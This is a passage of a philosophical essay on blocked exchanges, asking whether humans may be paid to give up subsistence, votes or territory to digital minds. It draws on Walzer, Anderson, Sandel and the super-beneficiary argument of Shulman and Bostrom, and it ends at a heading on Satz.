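# Blocked exchanges: whether humans may be paid to give up subsistence, political standing or territory to digital minds

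## Super-beneficiaries and the offer to pay humans for what they hold

A blocked exchange is a trade that is legally or morally forbidden even when both parties agree to it. Citizens may vote for any candidate but may not sell their votes. People may not sell themselves into slavery, and almost every country forbids them to sell a kidney, though they may donate one. The political theorist Michael Walzer popularized the term in the 1980s. Elizabeth Anderson, Michael Sandel and Debra Satz have since given different accounts of what is wrong with such sales, and critics have replied that a ban leaves willing adult buyers and sellers worse off. Almost all of this debate concerns trades between humans.

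A digital mind is a computer system with interests that matter for its own sake, if such systems come to exist. Many philosophers think that only a conscious machine could have such interests, though some think goals and preferences would be enough. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that some digital minds could draw far more well-being than any human can from the same amount of land, energy or money. They call such a being a super-beneficiary, and it need not have higher moral status than a human. Super-beneficiaries would want things that humans now hold, and they might be rich enough to pay a lot for them.

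The problem began as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters" that gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the victims lose. He pointed out that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Derek Parfit later remarked that it is hard to picture one life millions of times better than the best human life, but easy to picture millions of lives. Shulman and Bostrom avoid the word "monster" because they consider it a slur on beings that may one day exist, and they describe how engineers might build such beings.

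### How a machine could become a super-beneficiary

Copying is the simplest way for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries. Anyone with the hardware can duplicate a program exactly and quickly, while humans need nine months to produce an infant and many years to raise it. If digital minds earn enough to pay for new hardware, their number could grow exponentially until energy or raw materials run short. The group would then have strong claims because of its size, even if no single copy were happier or thriftier than a human.

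Digital minds may also cost less to sustain than humans. They need no food or housing, they do not fall ill, and virtual goods tend to be cheaper than physical ones. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, as an illustration, that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. If a month is as good for a digital mind as it is for a human, each unit of energy produces 120 times as much well-being when it sustains digital minds.

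Computer chips run through their cycles millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind with humanlike abilities might think thousands of times faster than a person and live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. The extra speed requires extra hardware, at first roughly in proportion. If energy use rises in step, the ratio of 120 to 1 stays about the same, but one individual can usefully spend more. A very rich human soon runs out of ways to turn another million into a better life, whereas a digital mind can keep buying subjective years. This assumes that subjective time is the right measure. If clock time is what counts, speed does not make a digital mind a super-beneficiary. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that the same computation run in half the time yields the same quantity of experience, but the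 Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the matter as an open question.

The last of the four routes is stronger pleasure. There was evolutionary pressure for pain to be more intense, second for second, than enjoyment, because a few moments in a fire can permanently end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters that much. Boredom and tolerance then reduce enjoyment further. An engineer designing a digital mind would not have to copy these limits. If its pleasant months were also five times as pleasant as a human's, the 120 would become 600.

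Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes by which a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary, any one of which would be enough. Some matter only on a particular theory of well-being (intense pleasure matters most if pleasure is what makes a life good), but a low cost of living matters on almost any theory.

### How speculative the premise is

The digital minds discussed here probably do not exist yet. The most detailed evidence on what specialists expect comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025. Respondents included digital-minds researchers, AI policy experts, philosophers and professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind more narrowly, as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle, 73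 per cent that one will eventually be created, and 50 per cent that one will be created by 2050. These figures may well be too high, because Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously.

Even this group was doubtful about super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind arrives by 2040, and asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years later, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5 per cent. The mean was 23.1 per cent, because a minority gave much higher figures. Sceptics thought that ten years was too short for the breakthroughs needed, or that firms would earn more from many small systems than from a few vast ones. Others doubted that welfare grows in step with computing power, or that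 "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything.

These doubts weaken the premise less than they first appear to. Caviola and Saad asked about the capacity of individual minds, whereas Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary by efficiency. A mind that lives as well as a human on a hundredth of the energy fits that definition but falls far below the survey's threshold. The same respondents expected digital minds to multiply fast. On their median estimates, the minds' collective capacity for welfare could match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one. For a human landholder, many efficient minds with pooled money would be as formidable a bidder as a single mind with an enormous capacity for welfare.

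Newer surveys have asked about consciousness, not super-beneficiaries. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers of 247 people recruited through two conferences on consciousness. Six per cent thought that some current AI systems are conscious and 39 per cent that some future ones will be, though the question had no "don't know" option. *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, written by Will, Mitch and colleagues for the Digital Minds Newsletter, summarises another study, in which about half of 553 academics attributed some degree of consciousness to current language models. Their general beliefs predicted their answers far better than their technical knowledge did. The gap between 6 per cent and about half is too wide to rely much on either figure.

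A buyer also needs property and the legal power to make a contract. Some legislatures are already moving to keep AI from having either. Will and colleagues report that statutes in Tennessee, Idaho and Utah deny legal personhood to AI. They also describe expert interviews in which all 27 people asked about such state bills had concerns. One concern was that the bans could prevent trade that would benefit both humans and machines.

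### Why payment looks like a way out

If the buyers do arrive, a simple utilitarian would compare how much good a unit of energy does for a digital mind and for a human, find a ratio of 120 to 1, and transfer the unit to the digital mind, then do the same with the next. Among humans, such transfers would slow down, since the hundredth loaf does a person less good than the first. But digital minds can be copied, so there can always be another one for whom the next unit is the first. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on this view, if everyone complied, humans ought to hand over everything and, once they were of no further use, die out. They do not recommend this themselves, and suggest a division that would leave humans 0.01 per cent of a very large total.

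A believer in rights starts instead from entitlements, which are claims that a person holds and others must respect, such as a claim to a plot of land, a vote or a guaranteed income. Someone else's larger gain does not cancel an entitlement. On many views of this kind, giving away one's own goods is admirable but optional, and giving away other people's is wrong.

Rights protect humans only in part. A farmer's title to a field does not settle who should get unclaimed resources or state aid, and Shulman and Bostrom think that super-beneficiaries could have the stronger claim to both. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) go further in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, arguing that if humans outrank other animals because they are more rational and have richer emotional lives, a machine that surpasses humans in the same respects might outrank them. One reply is that every being past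 a certain threshold has equal rights and that no higher threshold exists, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to place the highest threshold just below ourselves. They disagree about what follows. One is tempted to give up humanity's usual priority, and the other to give up or qualify the principles that threaten it.

Paying humans for what they hold seems to satisfy both utilitarians and believers in rights. Suppose a farmer's land gives the farmer 1 unit of well-being but would give a group of digital minds 120. The group offers goods worth 5 units to the farmer, and supplying them lowers the group's own well-being by 30. If the farmer accepts, the farmer is 4 units better off and the group is 90 units better off. Utilitarians approve because total well-being rises, and believers in rights can find no violation because the farmer gave up the claim freely.

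The two camps do not want the payment equally, though. If the digital minds had seized the land, total well-being would have risen by 119 units instead of 94, because the same resources produce less well-being in humans than in digital minds. A strict utilitarian therefore has no reason to pay the farmer except to avoid resistance or some other bad effect. The payment is a concession to the farmer's rights, and it succeeds only if money can satisfy those rights.

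The commodification objection is that some of the things humans hold should not be exchanged for money or other goods, however willing the seller and however high the price. If a rich man buys his neighbour's vote, something has gone wrong even if the neighbour is delighted with the bargain, and we do not usually ask whether the rich man paid enough. On this view, full payment for such goods does not show that nobody was wronged, and a higher offer would not change that.

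### Sales, takings and three kinds of claim

In a buyout, the holder accepts a payment to give up an entitlement. In a compensated taking, somebody removes the entitlement without the holder's consent and pays for it, as a government does when it buys a house compulsorily to make way for a railway. The house and the sum may be the same in both cases, but only in a buyout can the owner refuse and stay.

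A buyout and a compensated taking need different defenses. Defenders of a buyout can point to the seller's consent, and critics can question that consent because the seller may have been desperate or the buyer too persuasive. Bostrom and Shulman expect that powerful AI systems might find humans easy to persuade, and they suggest stricter standards of informed consent and "guardian" AIs to stand between people and such systems. A signature on a sale to such a buyer is weaker evidence of consent than usual. Defenders of a compensated taking cannot appeal to consent, so they have to show that the taking was justified and that the money makes up for the loss. An offer that comes with the threat of a taking if the holder refuses is closer to a taking than to a sale, even if the contract calls it a sale.

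Selling most of what humans own to digital minds raises no difficulty. Few people would see a reason to stop the sale of a painting or a block of shares, for example. Human claims to subsistence, political standing and territory are harder cases.

One thing humans might be paid to give up is subsistence, meaning the food, shelter and income that keep a person alive. This includes any guaranteed income, which digital minds that copy themselves quickly might also threaten by claiming equal shares of it. Someone who sells their subsistence for a lump sum may have nothing to live on once the money is spent.

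Political standing covers the vote, citizenship and a share of control over the law. Digital minds might not need to buy it if they were numerous enough to outvote humans. But where humans still hold it, selling it would give digital minds the power to make the rules for all later sales.

Territory combines ownership of land with the right to govern it. Land may have a single owner who can sell it alone, but the right to govern belongs to a whole people, who will seldom all agree to sell. If they sell by majority vote, only those who voted yes have accepted a buyout. For the rest, the sale is much closer to having property taken from them with compensation.

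## Walzer's blocked exchanges and what exactly they block

Michael Walzer gave the best-known account of blocked exchanges in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). The account takes up only a few pages of the chapter on money, but its reasoning comes from the book's wider theory of distributive justice, or who should get what. Walzer thought that different goods should go to different people for different reasons, while many philosophers of the time were looking for general principles to govern the distribution of everything.

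### From social meanings to complex equality

Walzer starts from the claim that goods are social products. People in a society make things together and decide together what they are for. The social meaning of a good is what it is to the people who value it, so the same object can be a different good in different places. Reiner (2025), in *Walzer and Justice*, retells Walzer's example of bread, which can be food, a sign of hospitality or, for Christians, the body of Christ.

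Walzer then argues that the meaning of a good settles how people should distribute it. Medical care exists to treat the sick, so it should go to the sick, whether or not they are rich or admirable. Public office should go to people who can do the job. Love is the right reason to start a romance, but not to appoint a judge. A sphere is a good, or a family of goods, together with the proper reasons for distributing it.

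Walzer objects when people can use success in one sphere to get what they want in the others. He calls a good dominant when it brings its owners many other goods that have little to do with it, and in modern societies he worries most about money and political power. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in April 1983, cited the example of George Pullman, who made railway carriages, built a town around his factory and tried to own his workers' lives as he owned his machines. On Walzer's view, owning a factory did not entitle Pullman to govern a town. Walzer's general rule is that nobody should receive a good merely because they hold a different one, without regard to what the good they receive means.

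A society that kept this rule would have what Walzer calls complex equality. Some people could be much richer than others, and some could win all the prizes, as long as they could not turn one advantage into the rest. Simple equality, in which everyone has the same amount of money, would not last, because people's different choices would soon make the amounts unequal again. But complex equality produces a society of equals only if different people win in different spheres. Walzer bets that they will, because human talents vary widely and one person seldom has them all.

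Walzer's rule might not stop humans from coming last in every sphere that rewards ability. If some digital minds were cleverer and faster than any human, they could win offices on ability, prizes on merit and money in fair trade without breaking the rule.

Walzer accepts buying and selling in general. He opens *Money and Commodities*, the chapter that contains the blocked exchanges, with Marx's description of money as a universal pander that couples people with goods across every moral barrier. He then asks what money may properly buy, and his answer includes most of what shops sell. He sees no harm in a merchant who flatters his customers, so long as the merchant is not selling votes or dangerous cars, or cornering the wheat market in a drought. But when money brings control over people as well as things, Walzer treats it as a form of political power.

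### What is on the list

Walzer presents the blocked exchanges as a plain list, and *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blog summary of the chapter, includes most of it. The reasons for blocking these exchanges differ a good deal.

The first entry on Walzer's list bans the sale of human beings, so that people cannot become property. Several others keep the rich from buying power over their fellow citizens. Voters may not sell their votes, officials may not sell their decisions, and neither political office nor criminal justice is for sale. Anyone who sold one of these would be selling a power that affects everyone else.

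Walzer's list of blocked exchanges includes exemptions from military service, jury duty and other communal work because citizens owe this work to one another. Someone who buys an exemption leaves the work to somebody else.

A larger group covers things the community guarantees to all its members, including freedom of speech and religion, the right to marry and have children, the right to leave, police protection and basic schooling. Nobody should need money to get them. Prizes, love and friendship are blocked partly by logic, since a person who buys a medal does not get the honour. Murder for hire and blackmail are on the list because they are crimes. Walzer also blocks what he calls desperate exchanges, such as taking a job at less than the minimum wage.

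The guaranteed goods on Walzer's list are less help against buyouts than they seem. A government may not charge citizens for free speech, but citizens may accept money to keep quiet, and many sign confidentiality agreements. A government may not sell exit permits, but an employee may take a bonus for staying in the country. Likewise, people could be entitled to basic welfare without paying for it and still be allowed to sell a guaranteed income once they have it. The block on selling votes is different because it directly restricts the person who holds the vote. Land is not on the list. Walzer discusses national territory elsewhere in the book, where he asks what a country with spare land owes to needy strangers.

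### The 300-dollar exemption

Walzer introduces his list of blocked exchanges with the conscription law that the United States Congress passed in 1863, during the Civil War. The law drafted men by lottery, but a drafted man could hire a substitute or pay the government a 300-dollar commutation fee to be excused. In a lecture published by the Carnegie Council (2009), Michael Sandel describes newspaper advertisements that offered 800, 1,000 or sometimes 1,500 dollars to anyone who would go to war in the advertiser's place. Andrew Carnegie, later a steel magnate, hired a substitute.

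Congress meant the fee to make exemption affordable for ordinary workers. Some cities and counties helped drafted men pay it, and insurance societies sold policies that covered it for a monthly premium. Even so, the fee was more unpopular than hiring substitutes. Newspapers ran headlines reading "Three Hundred Dollars or Your Life". In July 1863 anger over the draft and the fee led to riots in New York that lasted several days and killed more than a hundred people. Congress abolished the fee the following year but let drafted men keep hiring substitutes for the rest of the war.

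If people had objected only that the rich could escape the draft and the poor could not, the fee should have caused less anger, since it was the cheaper way out. Perhaps it seemed to put an official price on a man's life, whereas hiring a substitute was a private bargain that at least supplied another soldier. But the riots are weak evidence for this, because the rioters had other grievances and attacked Black New Yorkers in particular, and 300 dollars was still a great deal of money for a labourer.

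On Walzer's theory, it was wrong to let men avoid the 1863 Union draft by paying a fee or hiring a substitute, because citizens owed military service in common and being rich is not a reason to be excused from it. A lower fee would have let more men avoid service, but money still would not have been a good reason to excuse them.

A drafted man who paid for a substitute was escaping a duty, whereas a person who accepts a buyout gives up an entitlement. The seller was the substitute, who sold a service he could have given for free by volunteering. Armies also pay their ordinary soldiers, so it is unclear whether the objection is to letting one man take another's place, to paying him for it, or to letting the rich bid for him.

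### Giving, selling and trading on a market

Judith Andre tried to put Walzer's list in order in a 1992 taxonomy. She separated things that people should not be able to transfer at all from things that they may transfer but should not exchange for gain, and she compared exchange for money with barter. Agmon (2024), in *The moral limits of what, exactly?*, argues that Andre and most later writers still run together the selling of a good and the existence of a market in it. Agmon distinguishes four things that a critic of "markets" might be objecting to:

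- Alienation is the transfer of a good from one person to another, whether or not anyone pays.
- Commodification is buying and selling the good, for money or by barter.
- Marketization is trading the good within a market, a large-scale system in which prices depend on supply and demand and in which buyers need only the money and the wish to buy.
- Privatization is the transfer of a public good or service to private hands.

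Someone who objects to alienation will object to giving a thing away as well as selling it, while someone who objects only to commodification will not mind the gift. To separate commodification from marketization, Agmon imagines a government that buys and sells kidneys at fixed prices, and sells them only to patients who need them. This scheme might satisfy a critic who worries that rich patients exploit poor sellers in an open market, but a critic who thinks that a kidney should not have a price would still object.

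A good can have a price without having a market. Judges, for example, draw salaries, and the parties to a case often pay court fees, so Agmon counts judging as commodified. But judges may not choose whom to serve, even for free. Soldiers are also paid but may not choose whom they defend.

The 1863 law let men advertise for substitutes on a market and also let them buy exemptions from the government at a fixed price, outside any market. The fixed-price exemptions still let the rich stay at home while the poor went to war. This is awkward for Agmon, who links objectionable inequality to markets and finds it hard to imagine that buying and selling alone would produce it.

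Votes, kidneys, land and territory come out differently when one asks Agmon's four questions about each.

| | Alienation | Commodification | Marketization | Privatization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vote | Objectionable, even as a gift | Objectionable | Objectionable, because wealth then becomes political power | Does not arise, since each citizen already holds a vote |
| A kidney | Acceptable as a donation | Disputed | Widely opposed, because the rich may exploit the poor | Arises only if private firms take over a public service |
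| A plot of land | Acceptable | Acceptable | Usually acceptable, unless it leaves others without housing | Usually acceptable |
| A state's territory | Objectionable without the inhabitants' agreement, disputed with it | Disputed | Objectionable, because the richest bidder would govern | Objectionable if a private owner gains the right to govern |

A citizen may not give away a vote, even to a trusted friend, so offering a higher price doesn't make buying one permissible. A high price for a kidney might answer the objection that the seller is exploited, but not the objection to putting a price on a kidney at all. Selling a single plot of land raises little difficulty, but someone who buys every plot in a district may end up, like Pullman, with power over the people who live there.

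Whether territory may be sold depends largely on who the buyer is. Agmon cites Chiara Cordelli's argument that public institutions lose their legitimacy if they hand certain discretionary powers to private bodies. If Cordelli is right, a company or a single digital mind could not buy the right to govern a country. This objection might not apply to a self-governing community of digital minds, because it would itself be a public body.

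Agmon also separates whether an exchange is wrong from whether the law should forbid it. In one example, a social worker called Hanna sees nothing wrong in principle with buying and selling babies for adoption but firmly opposes a market in babies. If regulation could not keep the sales from turning into a market, Hanna would have a reason to ban them all. The same reasoning could apply to sales to digital minds. A farmer who sells one field to a digital mind may do no harm, but buyers who can copy themselves could quickly turn a few sales into a market.

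### Whether money is the problem

Jeremy Waldron doubts that goods should be sorted mainly by whether money may buy them. In *Money and Complex Equality*, Waldron (1995) argues that Walzer misunderstands how money influences social meanings, and offers a different explanation of why some payments are wrong. Waldron also thinks people should re-examine the meanings of goods.

The judge's salary supports this objection. Money may pay for judging but not for a verdict, so judging doesn't fit neatly into either the things money may buy or the things it may not. Medical care doesn't either, because a country that provides it according to need still has to decide how many nurses to hire and how many roads to do without, and it will normally compare the costs in money. Few people would think that this budgeting corrupts medicine.

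Walzer can reply that his general rule does not single out money. An official who gets the best hospital bed because of Party membership breaks the rule just as a rich patient who buys it does. So it would not matter whether digital minds offered energy or cures for disease instead of dollars. But with this reply Walzer would concede part of Waldron's point. A bribe is wrong because the verdict no longer depends on the facts and the law, and one can see that without a theory of the proper sphere of money. To judge whether a buyout is wrong, one would have to ask how the payment affects the good and the people who depend on it.

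### When people disagree about meanings

Dworkin's objection is more damaging, because he denied that there are shared meanings in the cases where people need a theory of justice. Americans in 1983 paid taxes for medical research and for the care of the old and the poor, but the better-off bought much better treatment than the poor received. This could mean that Americans assign medicine to the sphere of need and often fall short, that they assign it to the market and make exceptions, or that the mixture is itself their principle. Dworkin suspected Walzer of assuming a fixed set of spheres, each of which a society must accept whole or not at all. He also thought it was a mistake to base a theory of justice on convention. He called justice "our critic not our mirror", since people can always ask whether a convention is fair.

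In a letter to The New York Review of Books that July, Walzer denied that the spheres are fixed and distinguished disagreements over how to interpret a shared tradition from disagreements between people of radically different traditions. In the American argument over affirmative action, for example, both sides accepted that offices should have something to do with talent. In such cases, a critic can argue that one interpretation is deeper than another, much as a judge in a hard case works out the principles behind earlier decisions. People from radically different traditions may have no such principles in common, so politics must sometimes take the place of justice, and the two sides have to negotiate an arrangement that neither imposes on the other.

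Walzer had borrowed this picture of the judge from Dworkin, who replied that it did not help Walzer. When several principles fit the earlier decisions, Dworkin's judge chooses the one closest to what abstract justice requires, but Walzer cannot appeal to abstract justice. Dworkin also complained that Walzer treated each person as belonging to exactly one tradition. American liberals and religious conservatives agree that the state should treat everyone justly but disagree about how far it may interfere in people's moral lives, so whether they share a tradition depends on how abstractly one describes it.

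Reiner defends Walzer by identifying a value that people share even when they disagree about how to pay for medical care. On Reiner's reading, Walzer's case for public medical care rests on this value, a modern commitment to long life and the avoidance of pain. Few people today would choose, as Achilles did, a short and glorious life over a long and obscure one. An opponent has to show either that people lack this commitment or that selling medical care is compatible with it.

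Many Americans would say that a market in medicine, with help for the poor, is a good way to get the long lives they want. The shared commitment to long life does not prove them wrong, so Dworkin's objection still stands for medicine and probably for the size of a guaranteed income. Walzer's method works better for slavery and the sale of votes, where almost everyone already agrees about what the good means.

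### Buyers from outside and inside the community

Neither Walzer nor these critics considered digital minds. The closest case Reiner discusses is migration. Reiner calls it a stark test for the theory because cultural groups in one country may not share the meanings Walzer relies on. Digital minds might differ from a country's human residents more than any group of migrants does. A mind that can restore itself from a backup may not see illness and death as humans do, and it might value a family farm only as a site for solar panels.

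Suppose first that the digital minds live in a separate community. Human meanings would still govern what humans may do with their own institutions, just as a foreigner who regards votes as merchandise cannot buy one in a country that forbids it. But on Walzer's view the humans could not easily show that the offer was unjust by the digital minds' own standards, only that such things are not for sale in the human community. If both communities claimed the same unowned land, they would have to negotiate, and the richer side would have the advantage. Walzer's insistence on negotiated terms protects the humans from a compensated taking, but much less from an offer they are tempted to accept.

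If digital minds are members of the community, they help shape its shared meanings. Walzer accepts that these meanings change, and digital minds that can copy themselves could soon do most of the community's work and arguing. They might come to see votes as tradable, and the block on selling votes would then disappear before any human had sold one. Being in the majority would not settle the matter by itself, because Walzer's social critic can appeal to deeper commitments against current opinion. But those commitments also come from the life of a particular society, and they could change too.

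Dworkin drew attention to Walzer's view that a caste system is just in a society whose traditions accept it. Walzer would seemingly have to say the same about a mostly digital society in which everyone, including humans, had come to accept that humans belong at the bottom. A defender could reasonably reply that rich digital minds had produced this agreement by buying up schools and newspapers, and that an agreement produced by domination has no moral weight. But this reply relies on a standard for judging how a society arrives at its shared meanings, and that standard cannot simply be one of those meanings.

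### Thick and thin morality

Walzer's later book *Thick and Thin* (1994) offers a possible standard. A thick morality is the detailed set of meanings and principles that a particular society has worked out, including its rules for distributing medical care, offices and honours. A thin morality is the small part that recurs across societies, such as the rules against murder, torture and tyranny. People can support a protest against tyranny in a distant country without knowing or sharing the protesters' views on how to run a health service. In Walzer's view, people notice the thin rules when they compare the thick moralities that societies already have, and the thin rules are not a foundation on which those moralities were built.

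This helps only if digital minds accept the thin rules too. Walzer finds those rules by comparing human societies, whose members can all suffer and die, and minds with backups might have less in common with humans. If digital minds accept the rules, humans can object to being killed, enslaved or starved without first explaining what land or citizenship means to them. They can also object to the conquest of their country, even if the conqueror pays for it afterwards.

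Sales that both parties agree to are harder to rule out on these grounds. The ban on selling votes makes sense only in a society that holds elections, and many societies have not held them. Many societies let people sell land to outsiders. Under thin morality, it would be wrong for a buyer to use the land or the votes to set up a tyranny, but there is no general rule against selling either. A community that wants such a rule has to find it in its own thick morality and persuade its members, possibly including digital ones, to keep it.

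## The corruption objection in Anderson and Sandel, and the reply that what may be given may be sold

Walzer defended blocked exchanges by appealing to whatever meanings a community shares. Elizabeth Anderson and Michael Sandel instead raise the corruption objection, arguing that there are better and worse ways to value a good, and that people who sell certain goods value them in a worse way. The objection does not depend on a low price or a desperate seller, so if it is sound, it also applies when a digital mind makes a generous offer to a comfortable human. Its best-known critics, Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, reply that people may sell whatever they may give away.

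### Anderson on the ways of valuing a good

A farmer might value a tractor, a neighbour, a daughter and a vote in the village assembly, each in a different way. The farmer values the tractor for what it does and would gladly swap it for a better one. Respecting the neighbour means not treating him as a tool. The farmer loves the daughter and would not exchange her for a cleverer child. The vote is worth having partly because the other villagers have one too.

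Anderson (1990) built a theory of markets on differences like these in *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* and developed it in the book *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). In this theory, the lowest way of valuing a thing is to use it, which means making it serve one's own purposes regardless of any value it may have in itself. Market norms suit things that people may properly value in this way, and Anderson reserves the word "commodity" for them. Gifts need different norms because they express a tie between particular people, and political goods need others because citizens hold and enjoy them together.

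One object can have several kinds of value. *Commodification and Human Interests* (Koplin 2018) takes examples from Anderson's book. A dam in the Grand Canyon would realize the canyon's commercial value but damage its beauty. Selling off public spaces may increase economic freedom, but it leaves fewer places where people can meet as equals. Anderson therefore asks which kinds of value a market would promote and which it would neglect.

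The market norms themselves are familiar to anyone who shops. Rondel (2021), in *Semiotic Limits to Markets Defended*, quotes five of them from Anderson's article. None fits a political good such as the vote very well:

1. Market relations are impersonal. Buyer and seller may be strangers who owe each other nothing once the buyer has paid. Citizens still have to live under the same laws, and with one another, the day after an election.
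2. Each party may pursue its own advantage, within the law, without regard for the other's. A citizen voting on a new reservoir ought to think about the people whose houses it would flood.
3. The goods are exclusive, so a seller can keep their benefits from anyone who does not pay. A vote belongs to one person, but the law it helps to pass applies to everyone.
4. The market responds to wants and ignores the reasons behind them. In an assembly, "we want it and can pay for it" is not a reason that the other members need to accept.
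5. Dissatisfied customers mostly leave, which economists call "exit". Dissatisfied citizens can also complain, organize and vote, which is "voice".

The fifth norm matters most when the buyer is a digital mind that wants to govern. A human who had sold their vote would have only exit left, and leaving a country is much harder than changing shops.

Other entitlements fit market norms better. A wheat field fits all five norms, and so does a guaranteed income, perhaps even better, since money is the clearest case of something people value for its use. Someone who trades a monthly income for a lump sum swaps money for money, and it is hard to see what higher way of valuing the income the seller has abandoned. An opponent could say that the monthly payment is also a sign of membership in the community, but the seller could presumably sell the payment and remain a member. Anderson's theory therefore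 bears mainly on political standing, and on territory to the extent that people value it as a homeland.

For Anderson, a price does not by itself turn a good into a commodity. Koplin explains that a good becomes a commodity only when market norms alone govern how people produce, exchange and enjoy it. Doctors sell their labour but also answer to the norms of their profession, though a course handout, *Anderson's criticism of markets*, notes the danger that a profit-making firm will press them to perform unnecessary procedures on patients who can pay. A zoning law preserves a city's architecture while letting people trade its buildings. Similarly, a human community might sell land to digital minds under a contract requiring them to keep the footpaths open and leave the graveyard undisturbed.

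A liberal may ask why anyone's choice should yield to Anderson's views about how to value things. Anderson replies that liberals who care about freedom and autonomy, and who accept that there are many kinds of value, should want stricter limits on markets. People can realize some kinds of value only together. If most people in a village sell their votes, the rest lose the chance to govern the village together, even though they sold nothing. This is a good answer for shared goods, but it gives little reason to stop someone from selling a good that nobody else shares.

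### Sandel's coercion and corruption objections

In two Oxford lectures published as *What Money Can't Buy* (1998), Sandel separated two objections that people often treat as one. The coercion objection is that a sale made in dire need or under severe inequality is not truly voluntary. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed a starving family agrees only because hunger leaves no real choice. This objection appeals to the ideal of consent under fair conditions, so it would disappear if a society made its background conditions fair.

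The corruption objection is that buying and selling degrades certain goods. If selling organs violates the sanctity of the body, then it is wrong whether the seller is rich or poor. Sandel gives prostitution as another example. Some people object that poverty or addiction drives women into it, while others would object even if every prostitute were wealthy and liked the work.

Suppose a digital mind offers a woman ten million dollars for her vote in every future election. She owns her house, has savings for life and has taken a year of independent legal advice. She can easily refuse and go on living as before. The buyer may be a million times richer than she is, but Sandel's coercion objection concerns inequality severe enough to make the bargaining coercive. If the sale is still wrong, that objection cannot explain why.

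It is easier to make sure that a seller is rich than that she is well informed. Sandel discusses the Baby M case, in which Mary Beth Whitehead agreed, for a fee, to bear a child for William and Elizabeth Stern and then refused to give the baby up. The Sterns' lawyers argued that she had known what she was agreeing to because she already had children. Sandel doubts this, since raising one's own children does not teach anyone what it is like to bear a child and hand it over for money. Similarly, forty years of voting may not teach a person what it is like to live without a vote. A trial period might help, but legal advice alone would not, so even a careful seller could be poorly informed when she agrees to a permanent sale.

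Sandel thinks free choice can make a sale worse. Thomas Hicks, a country doctor in Georgia, secretly sold about 200 babies between 1951 and 1965, many of them born to unmarried women whom he had persuaded not to have abortions. Sandel considers commercial surrogacy more troubling than some of this baby-selling because brokers recruit women to conceive for pay, whereas Hicks did not encourage the women to become pregnant. By the same reasoning, a digital mind that advertised for votes would do something worse than one that accepted a few from people who had already stopped voting.

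Coercion objections all rest on the same ideal of consent, but a corruption objection needs a separate account of each good. For political goods, Sandel relies on the republican tradition, in which being free means sharing in self-government. Self-government requires civic virtues such as concern for the common good and a willingness to sacrifice for it. Sandel distinguishes a modest version of this view, in which these virtues matter because they sustain a free society, from a stronger one, in which taking part in politics is itself essential to a good life.

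The difference between the versions would matter if digital minds governed well. Suppose they bought human votes and then protected everyone's freedom more reliably than human voters had. On the modest version, there would be little to object to except the risk that the good government would not last. On the stronger version, humans would have lost something no government could provide, because they would no longer be the ones deliberating and deciding. But many people who never vote seem to live well, so the stronger version needs more defense than Sandel gives it in the lectures.

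Sandel supports the republican account by asking why it is disreputable to sell one's vote to a party boss for 500 dollars but not to vote for a 500-dollar tax cut. One answer is that the tax cut comes from public money, but Sandel thinks that makes the tax cut worse. Another is that politicians may break their promises, but voters can discount an unreliable promise. If the trouble is that bribes are secret and go to only a few people, an open market in votes would solve it. Sandel concludes that if democracy merely adds up preferences, there is no good reason to ban the sale of votes.

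But at least one good reason to ban vote sales does not depend on any republican ideal. Someone who thinks that democracy adds up preferences can also think that each person's preferences should count equally, and in a market for votes the preferences of the rich would count for more. If the buyers were as rich as digital minds might be, most people's preferences could soon count for nothing.

### The argument in steps

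Applied to political standing, the corruption argument runs as follows:

1. People ought to value a share in self-government as a responsibility that they hold together with their fellow citizens.
2. Anyone who sells that share treats it as a means to private gain.
3. Treating it as a means to private gain degrades it, or weakens the practice that makes it worth having.
4. There is a moral objection to degrading a good of this kind, even when buyer and seller agree to the sale and both profit from it.
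5. So there is a moral objection to selling a share in self-government, even when the sale is free and the price is generous.

The price does not appear in any of the premises, so raising the offer from ten million dollars to a hundred million does not affect the argument. Nor does it matter that the buyer could get 120 times as much well-being as the seller from the same resources. Even a buyer's sincere admiration for human self-government is irrelevant, because the second premise concerns what the seller does. For the same reason, the argument does not cover compensated takings, because someone whose vote is removed by a government has not sold it, even if they are compensated.

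The conclusion is only that there is an objection to the sale. Sandel says the law should sometimes permit a corrupting sale, because a ban can also do harm. He also allows that Hicks may have done more good than harm by placing unwanted children with loving parents. A higher price cannot remove the objection to selling a vote, but some other benefit might outweigh it.

The first premise raises the question of where proper ways of valuing come from, and Sandel sees problems with two answers. If they come from current social practice, they change whenever the practice does, and critics of a new market lose the standard they judge it by. Deriving them from the essential nature of a practice requires the critic to believe that nature fixes the purposes of things like parenthood and voting. Sandel tries to avoid both problems by arguing from analogies and revising his starting judgments as he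 goes. For instance, someone who starts out accepting sperm sales and rejecting baby-selling may consider commercial surrogacy and come to doubt sperm sales too.

Digital minds might not share the judgments these arguments start from, just as they might not share the social meanings Walzer relies on. A human deciding whether to sell can rely on his or her own considered judgment, so this is not a serious difficulty for the seller. It is more serious for a legislature that wants to forbid the sale and has to justify the ban to digital citizens.

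### Satz's doubt that corruption gives much guidance

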